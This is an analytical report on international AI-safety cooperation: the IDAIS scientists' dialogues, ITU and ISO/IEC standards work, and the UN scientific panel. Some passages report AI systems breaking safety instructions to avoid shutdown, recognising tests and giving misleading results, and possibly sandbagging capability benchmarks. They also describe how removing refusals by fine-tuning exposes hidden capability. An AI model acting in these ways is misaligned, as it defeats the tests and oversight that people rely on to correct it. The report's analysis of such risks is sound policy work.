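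Academies from rival countries have done little together on AI risk. The science academies of the G20 countries, which include the American, Chinese and Russian ones, made joint recommendations on AI in 2024, but these dealt mostly with its economic and social effects. The American and Chinese academies have announced no agreement on severe risks. When the United States and China renewed their general science agreement in December 2024, they restricted it to basic research and excluded technologies such as AI.

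In October 2023 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The four met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, and called for coordinated action against unacceptable risks, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre, CHAI.

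Four more dialogues have followed. The details below come from the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and from Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which reproduces the London statement.

| Date and place | Main subject | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 March 2024, Beijing | Extreme risks | Red lines that no system may cross; registration of the largest training runs |
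| 5–8 September 2024, Venice | AI safety as a "global public good" | Emergency agreements between national authorities; proof of safety before release; funds for research on verification |
| 22–25 July 2025, Shanghai | AI systems that deceive people | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring; red lines that others can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| 17–19 April 2026, London | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Tests and delayed release above agreed thresholds; shared threat reports; compulsory screening of DNA orders |

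The Beijing red lines are the most specific proposals in the series. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, act to gain undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Systems should also be unable to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about how close they are to crossing the other lines. The signatories wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also proposed that countries admit AI products only from states that an international audit had found to enforce these standards.

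The emphasis moved to institutions at the Venice meeting. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. It proposes an international body of national safety authorities and warning thresholds at capability levels below the red lines. A developer whose model passed a threshold would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince scientists the design was safe.

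Participants at the London meeting turned to terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups, and predicted that even those with minimal capacity would gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. Washington and Beijing can agree more easily on a threat from third parties than on limits to their own laboratories. But the signatories also judged delays especially important for the most capable open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once people download them. This was awkward for Chinese industry because the best such models are Chinese. Yao and Zhang both signed. This falls short of the test for shared facts, since they were not accepting a test result that embarrassed their government, but it comes closer than anything in the earlier statements.

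### What governments took up

On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* by FAR.AI, a research organisation whose chief executive signed the statement. Officials can express enthusiasm in a meeting without committing to anything, so later documents are better evidence of their support.

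Several official statements echo the scientists' warnings. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union listed deception and self-replication without human approval among possible severe risks. China did not sign the statement, but the Chinese company Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement, joined a parallel set of company commitments. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that warned of future systems copying themselves and seeking power. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI and collects encouraging statements of this kind.

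The echoes may have a common source, since Western safety researchers were already testing models for self-replication in 2023 and both the dialogues and the governments drew on their work. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists, describes Xi's speech as his first known mention of losing control of AI. Its contributors doubt that he meant what safety researchers mean, because a party journal had just used "human control" more broadly, to include people keeping their own judgement and power in an age of AI.

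The demands that would have most burdened governments or companies have had little effect. No government requires a third of AI research spending to go to safety, and none bases market access on an international audit. Some countries had forms of registration, but these began before the Beijing meeting. China began requiring companies to file public chatbots with regulators in 2023. That October, President Joe Biden ordered American developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

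The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, is a more plausible case of influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to concerns among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and to well-placed people who took part in international forums such as the 2023 summit. Such people fit Haas's description of experts who bring a network's ideas into government. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who signed the Beijing and Venice statements, has chaired the expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. Here too the dialogues were only one forum among several. The unofficial talks with the clearest link to official diplomacy were a separate series on AI and national security. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, the Brookings Institution and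 Tsinghua have run the series since 2019, and it helped prepare the governments' 2024 meeting in Geneva.

Singapore has meanwhile given scientists from both countries a government-backed forum. Its second scientific exchange on AI safety, in May 2026, produced Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus* (2026), a report on research priorities whose contributors include researchers from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI Safety Institute. The report is not an agreement between national bodies. The head of Singapore's institute has also signed IDAIS statements, so the two networks overlap.

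### Advice on running a dialogue

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), published the day the first IDAIS statement came out, draws on earlier unofficial diplomacy to advise organisers. It recommends politically neutral funders, a rule against reporting who said what, and participants from third countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers. It also suggests neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland, and shared glossaries like the one CISAC produced. It favours joint work on technical questions over anything that resembles a negotiation. Fynn Heide now heads the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS.

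The dialogues follow some of this advice. The Safe AI Forum takes no money from AI companies, and scientists from Singapore, Canada and Britain attend. But each meeting ends with a signed statement, and people who have to agree on a text within three days are negotiating. A joint experiment like the one the seismologists ran in 1984 would fit the advice better. The dialogues have not produced one, although the field has many contacts. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than those of any other two countries, and that China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017.

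Guest and colleagues also warn of possible harm. Participants could pass on ideas for building stronger models, or come away more excited than worried about AI. At home, critics may accuse them of dealing with an adversary, and officials may see them as conducting foreign policy without permission. The Logan Act, a US law from 1799, makes it a crime for private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments in a dispute with the United States. No court has convicted anyone under it, but politicians still bring it up.

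### Who attends and what they can say

The Soviet Academy chose the delegates for Pugwash, and the party's Central Committee approved them. The organisers of the AI dialogues issue their own invitations. Guest and colleagues advise them to pick people who will engage constructively. This makes for a better meeting, but a consensus among people invited for their concern about AI risk is weak evidence of what other experts think. The organisers' page lists 47 signatories, none with a Russian affiliation. Eleven of them signed all of the first three statements, and two of those eleven run the Safe AI Forum. All four founders were still taking part in London in 2026. The dialogues therefore pass the test as a means of contact, because they kept the same people in touch while official talks lapsed.

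Governments can still influence who attends. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. None of the five dialogues has taken place there.

Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than the Americans do, which may limit what they can say. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer that depends on state money and whose leaders have signed several of the statements. However, China permits public discussion of losing control of AI. Yao has argued in public there that people may find it hard to control AI smarter than they are, according to Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed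 the Shanghai statement, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Criticism of China's own military use of AI would be a better test of how freely participants can speak, and the published statements contain none. American participants who work for AI companies also face limits, because they cannot discuss unreleased models.

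The scientists have had better access to the Chinese government than to the American one. They met senior Chinese officials after both the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, but the organisers report no such meeting with senior American officials. According to the governance institute Tsinghua I-AIIG, Senator Bernie Sanders has discussed AI risk with American and Chinese scholars, but a single senator cannot commit the United States to anything. Pugwash had better access in Washington. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, attended its Moscow conference at the end of 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

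## The International Telecommunication Union and AI standards committees

Engineers on standards committees write the specifications that companies build to, so they can change what companies do without a new law, whereas the scientists who sign statements at the AI dialogues can only ask companies to test their models. Chinese and American engineers sit together on two sets of committees that now write AI standards. The first belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency in Geneva. The second is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which are both outside the UN.

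### Why rivals stay in the ITU

Twenty European states, including Russia, founded the ITU in Paris in 1865, when clerks at many borders still copied telegrams by hand for the next country's operators. It later took on telephones, radio and satellites. It now has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, such as companies and universities, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The Soviet Union, which walked out of WHO, stayed in the ITU throughout the Cold War.

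Rival governments work together in the ITU mainly because radio waves cross borders, and two strong transmitters on one frequency can drown each other out. Governments therefore use a binding treaty, the Radio Regulations, to agree which bands aircraft, ships, mobile phones and satellites may use. They revise it every three or four years at a world conference. Shanghai is due to host the next one in autumn 2027, and American officials will almost certainly go, because American companies need the frequencies.

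Satellites need even more coordination. A government that plans a satellite network sends its planned orbits and frequencies to the ITU, which publishes them. Other governments then have four months to object that the new network would interfere with theirs, and engineers from the countries concerned negotiate changes. Once the ITU has entered the network in its master register, later networks have to avoid interfering with it. At the end of 2025 China filed plans for about 200,000 satellites. A state outside the ITU could still launch satellites, but it would have no recognised claim to the frequencies they use.

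International telephone calls depend on an ITU numbering plan, which gives Russia the code 7 and China 86. Taiwan has no seat at the ITU, but callers can still reach it on 886. Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026) reports that Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American who heads the ITU, told members in November that no country could make its networks resilient alone. An agency head would be expected to say this, but governments act as if they agree. When President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations in January 2026, the ITU was not among them.

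The ITU also handles complaints between hostile states. A government whose signals suffer interference complains to the government responsible, and if that fails, it can go to the Radio Regulations Board, whose twelve elected members do not represent their countries. In 2024 several European states complained of interference with their satellites. The board concluded that the interference appeared to come from ground stations in Russia and asked Moscow to stop it. Around the same time it upheld a complaint by Iran that Starlink, the American satellite internet service, was operating there without a licence, and it asked the United States and Norway, which had registered the satellites, to act. The European complaints continued, and Starlink terminals went on working in Iran.

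The board made findings that embarrassed Russia and the United States, but neither government changed its behaviour much in response. Similarly, ITU monitoring during the Cold War traced the jamming of Western broadcasts to the Soviet Union and its allies, and the jamming ended only when Mikhail Gorbachev decided to stop it. Rivals follow the radio rules where interference would hurt them too, but not where they gain from interfering.

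### From study group to recommendation

The ITU's technical standards are called recommendations and, unlike the Radio Regulations, are not binding. Study groups write them, each covering a field such as cybersecurity or multimedia. A government or company submits a proposal, and if the study group takes it up, an editor drafts a text with whichever experts attend. Drafting can take a year or two, and the few people who come to every meeting strongly influence the result. The study group then sends the draft through one of two approval processes.

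| | Purely technical texts | Texts that could affect regulation |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The study group agrees that the draft is ready | The study group agrees that the draft is ready |
| Review | Members have four weeks to comment online | Governments have at least three months to reply |
| Approval | Automatic if nobody raises a serious objection; otherwise a further review | 70 percent of the governments that reply must let it proceed, and no government at the final meeting may oppose it |

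Most recommendations take the first route, so governments often pay little attention. The second gives every government at the final meeting a veto.

A recommendation gains force when companies follow it or when a government writes it into law or purchasing rules. Some are now widely used. For example, the certificates that let a web browser check that it has reached a bank's real site follow X.509, which the ITU first published in 1988. Many others have had little effect. Since approval requires only that nobody objects strongly, the number of recommendations a country sponsors is a poor measure of its influence.

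Study groups can also set up focus groups to explore a new subject. These are open to people from outside the ITU, but they can only write reports. A study group has to take up their work before it can become a recommendation.

### Quarrels over members and powers

The ITU's highest body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, a meeting of all members normally held every four years. It chooses the leadership, sets the budget and revises the resolutions that direct the staff's work. Most of the political fights have also taken place there.

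In 1965 the conference excluded South Africa over apartheid. In October 1982, weeks after the IAEA had rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, Arab states tried to exclude Israel from the conference in Nairobi because of its invasion of Lebanon. The US secretary of state, George Shultz, announced that the United States would leave any UN body that excluded Israel and withhold its payments. The delegates voted 61 to 57 to condemn Israel instead of excluding it. The US threat probably mattered more than the subject of the meeting, since many of the same governments had voted against Israel at the IAEA.

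The dispute in Dubai in December 2012 was about the ITU's powers. Governments met there to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how networks exchange traffic across borders. Russia, supported at first by China and several Arab states, wanted to give governments a formal role in running the internet. The United States and its allies wanted to leave that to the companies and technical bodies that already did it. Russia's proposal was withdrawn, but the chair put through a non-binding resolution on the internet late one night after asking for a "feel of the room". Eighty-nine states signed the new treaty and 55 did not.

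Telephone calls and internet traffic continued as before. States that had refused the new treaty kept to the old one, and private companies had long ago settled most practical questions by contract. The ITU therefore survived the split partly because the treaty no longer mattered much. The dispute continues. Before the 2026 conference, some members wanted to reopen the treaty and others wanted to end the reviews of it, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports that African states submitted a further amendment two days before the meeting opened. The *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) from the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that defends the existing arrangements, describes the conference as coming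 at a critical juncture for the internet.

The ITU elected its leader in Bucharest in September 2022, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, a long-serving ITU official, beat Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy minister who had also worked for the Chinese company Huawei, by 139 votes to 25. USCIB, an American business association, had supported her. Russia also lost its seat on the Council, which runs the ITU between conferences, but it kept its membership and its places in the study groups. Russia's opponents took the same approach at WHO.

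Bogdan-Martin won a second term in Doha in November 2026 with 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. At most nine delegations voted against her or spoiled their ballots, so at least sixteen of the states that had backed Ismailov either switched sides or did not vote. The ballot is secret, but China and Russia may well have supported her. The vote came seven weeks after President Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). Most members evidently did not hold his policy against an American candidate whose job is to keep networks running.

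### Benchmarks, robots and agents

The ITU began working on AI because telephone companies use machine learning to manage their networks, but its AI work now extends well beyond telecommunications. Recommendation F.748.44, adopted in March 2025, concerns benchmarks for foundation models, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing large general-purpose models. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the recommendation's backers call it the first international standard of its kind and are turning it into a testing system they describe as global public infrastructure. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) leads this effort.

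In July 2026 the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva, held the same week as the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, hosted the launch of an international initiative to develop the testing system. The ITU also started two focus groups there, one on embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and one on how to verify the identity of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Stokel-Walker lists Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments among the backers. The embodied AI group has Chinese leaders and will next meet in Hangzhou.

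The work on agents comes closest to AI risk. When an agent does damage on another country's computers, that country first needs to know whose agent it is and whom to call. An identity system like the certificates for websites could provide this information, and it would help with the kind of incident notification that nuclear states agreed on after Chernobyl. It would work best for ordinary mistakes by registered agents. A criminal would not register an agent, and a model that had escaped its developer's control might use a stolen identity. Even so, quickly ruling out every registered agent would narrow an investigator's search.

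These groups bring companies and governments from both blocs into the same meetings, but the American government is not leading them. At the same summit, the ITU unveiled the AI for Good Global Commission, which has more than 40 members, including executives of Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is a member. The commission is meant to widen access to AI and build trust in it, but it cannot make rules. Critics objected in an open letter that it had no members from civil society or universities. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, told a panel in Geneva that binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the present political climate.

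### What Doha decided about AI

Four years earlier the United States had wanted the ITU to work on AI. In September 2022 it and Canada submitted a draft resolution on the subject, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022). The Bucharest conference merged this with a European draft and adopted the result as ITU Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). Its opening paragraphs refer to the UN's development goals and the digital divide, which shows that most members saw AI as a development issue.

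At the ITU's 2024 standards assembly, Australia, Canada and the United States (2024) proposed a resolution on AI standards "in support of telecommunications" that emphasized sharing information and building skills. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional group whose members include China, India and Iran, called for standards "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in its *New Res (AI)*. An engineer from China Telecom led the drafting of that text, with colleagues from India, Malaysia and Iran. The assembly adopted a resolution whose title closely follows the Western proposal's and does not mention safety.

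In telecommunications committees, safety and trustworthiness usually mean that an AI system managing a network is reliable and secure, so the dispute over safety wording does not show that China wanted tests of dangerous capabilities and the West resisted them. But the wording would have broadened the ITU's mandate, which the Western text kept narrow.

In October 2026 the United States filed a paper for the Doha conference that would have narrowed Resolution 214 further. It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" throughout with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, not just AI beyond human ability. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an article by the former ITU official Anthony Rutkowski, the paper would also have removed references to shared concerns and barred the ITU from work that supports AI governance,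 regulation and ethics. Such a ban would have cut into the ITU's existing programme. *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, the secretary-general's report to the ITU Council, lists "Standards and Policy" as one of three categories of the agency's AI activities and notes a request for more money.

Five other proposals to amend the resolution came from African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and a joint group of China, India and Vietnam. Rutkowski calls all five modest. China and India fought over their border as recently as 2020, so their joint proposal is a small example of rivals cooperating in a technical body.

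The United States wanted the ITU to manage orbits and frequencies efficiently and stay out of AI policy, but it was not trying to weaken the agency as a whole. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) asked members to leave the ITU's constitution and convention unchanged for the sake of stability. The ITU's register of American papers, also titled *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), includes one on making the processing of satellite filings more transparent and predictable.

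The conference ended on 27 November. Of the 194 members, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, as the adopted texts are called, according to CircleID. The gap of 21 is not a protest like the one in Dubai, or at least nobody has reported one, and delegations often lack the authority to sign on the day. The ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, so the public account of the decisions is its closing announcement, which Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reproduces. On AI, the members agreed to:

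- promote the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies
- support international AI standards and best practices that make networks more efficient and resilient
- help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI

Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes the outcome as an expansion of the ITU's work on AI. The American attempt to rename the subject seems to have failed, since the ITU's announcement still uses "AI", although the ITU could have kept the term even if the resolution had changed it. The fate of the proposed ban on governance work is less clear. The announcement lists nothing on governance, regulation or ethics, which could mean that the Americans won this point or only that the ITU's press office avoided it.

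The announcement also does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, loss of control, misuse of AI to make weapons, or any duty to report AI accidents. "Secure and interoperable use" concerns whether systems resist attack and work together. The conference therefore allowed the ITU's engineers to continue working on benchmarks and agent identity, but did not instruct them to apply that work to severe risks. An agreement that 179 states could accept three weeks after such a dispute was likely to be about uses of AI that nobody opposes.

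### The joint committee of ISO and IEC

Unlike the ITU, ISO and IEC have national standards bodies as members. China's is part of its government, while the American member of ISO, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private organisation funded largely by companies. Each country has one vote, however many experts it sends. In 2017 ISO and IEC set up a joint subcommittee on AI, called SC 42. About forty countries vote in it, including the United States, China and Russia, and about two dozen more observe.

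American and Chinese influence overlap in this committee. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, which handles documents and schedules. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its first chair, Wael Diab, was based in the United States but worked for Huawei at the time. Chinese experts have led its working group on computational methods.

A standard goes through several drafts in a working group before the national bodies vote on it. At the main vote, two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. One hostile government therefore cannot block a text, as it can under the ITU's stricter procedure. SC 42 has used this process to agree on vocabulary, guidance for managing risk and, in December 2023, its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

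ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The organisation must decide which of its activities the management system covers, name the people responsible, assess risks and effects on people, choose measures to deal with them, and carry out internal audits. An annex lists 38 possible measures, such as keeping logs, documenting where data came from and telling users about incidents. The organisation can leave out any it considers irrelevant if it explains why. A certificate lasts three years, and the auditor visits every year.

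The auditor inspects the organisation and does not have to test the model. Suppose two companies both list "our model could help someone make a pathogen" as a risk. The first has biologists spend months trying to extract dangerous instructions. The second asks the model fifty questions, notes that it refused most of them, and records the risk as low. Both could be certified if they follow their own written procedures. A good auditor might question the second company's method, but the standard requires no specific test and sets no score at which the company would have to hold back its model.

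ISO/IEC 42001 deliberately leaves the details to its users, which is sensible for many of them. Without that flexibility, a hospital that buys software and a company that builds frontier models could not both use it. But the flexibility limits what a certificate proves. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, and its tests for dangerous capabilities come from its own policy. European standards bodies have also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is not sufficient for the European Union's AI law, and are writing a separate standard focused on product safety.

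The standard has more value as common ground between rivals. It gives Chinese and American companies the same words for roles, risks and incidents, much as the American and Chinese academies' glossary did for nuclear terms. Companies in both countries have reason to seek certification because customers ask for it. The standard has therefore changed behaviour on both sides, which is the test for common rules, but it does not cover the most dangerous behaviour.

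### Could a laboratory find a dangerous capability this way?

F.748.44 looks more promising than ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose because it covers tests of the model itself. CAICT describes four elements of a benchmark under the recommendation: the abilities to test, the dataset of questions, the method and the software tools. A laboratory might, for example, want to use this framework to find out whether its new model would help an untrained person make a pathogen.

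The laboratory would first have to add that ability to the list, which is easy, and would then need questions to test for it. Some exist already, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that the Center for AI Safety and its partners released in 2024. It leaves out the most sensitive knowledge and uses related questions as a substitute. More realistic questions would be dangerous to publish, and they would stop working once they leaked, because developers could train models on them, knowingly or not. That makes them hard to include in an open standard.

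The method is a bigger difficulty, because benchmarks record what a model does when asked, and its developer has usually trained it to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four possible answers each. The model refuses 600 and answers 400, of which it gets 75 percent right. It scores 300 out of 1,000, or 30 percent, slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. If someone then removes the refusals with a little extra training, which often costs little when the model is openly available, the model answers all 1,000 questions, still gets 75 percent right, and scores 750. The first score was low because the model refused questions it could have answered, so a laboratory that reported only that score would have missed the danger. A model that deliberately hid its abilities during the test could cause the same error, and removing the refusals might not reveal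 those abilities.

Even 75 percent would not settle the question, because knowing facts about biology is different from being able to coach a beginner through laboratory work. The laboratory needs a trial with people to test that. It might ask 200 novices to carry out a harmless procedure that requires the same skills, giving half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. If 12 of the 100 with the model succeed and 4 of the 100 without it do, the model seems to have tripled the success rate. But chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty, so a careful laboratory would want a bigger trial. Someone must then decide whether a rise from 4 to 12 percent is dangerous enough to delay the release. That depends on how many people might try and how much harm one success could do, which benchmarks don't measure.

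So a laboratory could use F.748.44 to organise and report a test for a dangerous capability, but the standard would not require it to run such a test or define what result should cause concern. A shared format could still be of some use. If Chinese and American laboratories both had to state whether they had removed a model's refusals before testing it, each could better judge the other's results. National safety institutes could also add secret questions to a public method. The seismologists in Geneva likewise began by agreeing on how to report readings, and only later exchanged full recordings.

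Adding such a requirement to the ITU's standard would not be technically difficult. An engineer could propose it in a study group next year. But the American government's position at Doha makes it doubtful that an American delegation would support it, and American laboratories run the most advanced tests of this kind.

### Who steers the committees

Western critics have complained for years that China uses standards bodies to promote its companies and its political values. Their best-known example from the ITU is New IP, a redesigned internet protocol that Huawei and Chinese partners proposed in 2019. Critics feared that it would give network operators, and the governments behind them, more control over users. In the same year the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies such as ZTE and Dahua were drafting ITU standards for facial recognition. The content of ITU standards matters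 most in poorer countries, which often adopt them as national policy because they lack the resources to write their own.

The Chinese government treats standards as a national priority and subsidises participation, and Chinese companies face pressure to vote together. In 2018 Chinese social media users attacked the computer maker Lenovo for having voted two years earlier, in a different standards body, for an American company's 5G technology over Huawei's. Lenovo's founder publicly defended the company's patriotism. Houlin Zhao, the Chinese engineer who led the ITU from 2015 to 2022, dismissed American security warnings about Huawei in 2019. In AI, China's influence on the ITU's benchmark and robot work is clear from who leads it.

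Leading a group does not guarantee the result, though. Western governments and the internet's existing technical bodies opposed New IP, and the ITU's study groups dropped it in 2020. The 2024 assembly chose the Western title for its AI resolution, an American runs the ITU, and ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat. Because recommendations are voluntary, companies can decline to adopt a biased one. Chinese influence has been strongest where few others took part and weaker where others contested it.

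Arnaud Taddei, a Broadcom executive who chairs the ITU's study group on security, made this case in Geneva in July. He complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while the Chinese "have planned it, they have organized themselves," according to Stokel-Walker. Taddei has an interest in better attendance at his meetings, but the record supports him. American companies also stayed away from some standards meetings because they feared breaking US export controls, until the government made an exception for standards work.

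Attendance costs money, and Western companies prefer to send their engineers to standards bodies led by companies rather than governments, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's protocols. They think that sending more people to the ITU would give its work on AI an authority it does not deserve. This argument is reasonable for internet protocols, which other bodies already maintain. It is weaker for tests of frontier models, because no other standards body has settled how to do them, and Beijing would give little weight to a method that American companies wrote among themselves.

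In Doha, the United States filed more than a dozen papers and tried to stop the ITU's governance work altogether. A ban would have prevented China from steering that work, but it would also have closed one of the few official places where Chinese and American engineers could develop a test together. If the Americans instead stay out of the benchmark groups, the work will go ahead under CAICT's leadership, and American laboratories will have no reason to accept the results.

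CAICT could address this without waiting for Washington by publishing a poor result for a leading Chinese model, with enough detail for a foreign laboratory to repeat the test. That would be better evidence of its independence than any wording a Western delegate could negotiate into a standard.

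## The United Nations scientific panel and dialogue on AI

Governments wrote the mandates of WHO and the ITU for epidemics and telecommunications, so a member can always object that governing AI is outside their remit, as the United States did in Doha. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies specifically for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts who assess the evidence each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither can make rules, but every UN member may attend the Dialogue, and the panel includes scientists from the United States, China and Russia, which is rare among bodies that deal with severe AI risk.

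### Forty experts and one vote

The Assembly adopted the founding resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The United States could have forced a vote, as it did at the same meeting on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, where it cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The resolution limits the panel to civilian AI and to reviewing existing research. It also allows no more than two members to share a nationality or employer.

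Secretary-General António Guterres chose forty nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They came from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany and one each from Russia, Iran and Israel. The members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also helped found the scientists' dialogues on AI safety, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

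By February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, the United States had decided to object. Its representative demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while America's European allies voted in favour, as Newsday reported. At the same meeting the Assembly gave an American a seat on the UN's inspection unit without a vote, so the United States was objecting to UN work on AI rather than to UN appointments in general.

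The American vote did not affect the two American members, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado. The US government did not send them, so it cannot recall them as it could recall diplomats from a committee. The drawback is that it also has no stake in what they write.

Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. The Ukrainian delegate said that the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, had close links with a state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Neznamov has worked for Sberbank, which develops AI models. The concern is fair, but it applies more widely, since the Italian member, Silvio Savarese, is chief scientist of the American software company Salesforce. The panel's first report lists Sberbank's GigaChat among the world's open-weight projects and the bank's AI Journey conference alongside the Bletchley and Seoul summits. These mentions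 are harmless, but Ukrainian readers would notice them. Britain had asked the members to publish rules for handling evidence and disagreements. Two days after the panel presented its report, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

### What the panel found about severe risks

Much of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concerns jobs, schools, languages and children, but the panel also writes that reliable methods for "retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and giving misleading results, so a model that passes may be less safe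 than it looks. The panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

The evidence on misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. The panel reports that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers within weeks. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending two malformed packets. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6 to 83.1 percent in about a year.

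The members are less sure about biological risks. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous agents, but the members call the actual extent of the risk "poorly understood". The difference is reasonable, because researchers can let a model attack software in a closed test and count its successes, but nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment with a pandemic. The members also treat biological and chemical misuse that concerns the military as outside the panel's mandate.

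Some of the findings are awkward for Washington and others for Beijing. The panel notes that developers, most of the leading ones American, largely design the safety tests for their own models and set their own thresholds for holding a model back, without outside verification. It also concludes that developers of open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese, have almost no way to prevent misuse. Two Chinese and two American scientists put their names to both findings. Their agreement comes closer to meeting the test for shared facts than the London statement of the scientists' dialogues, because the panel has members from more countries and they did not choose each other.

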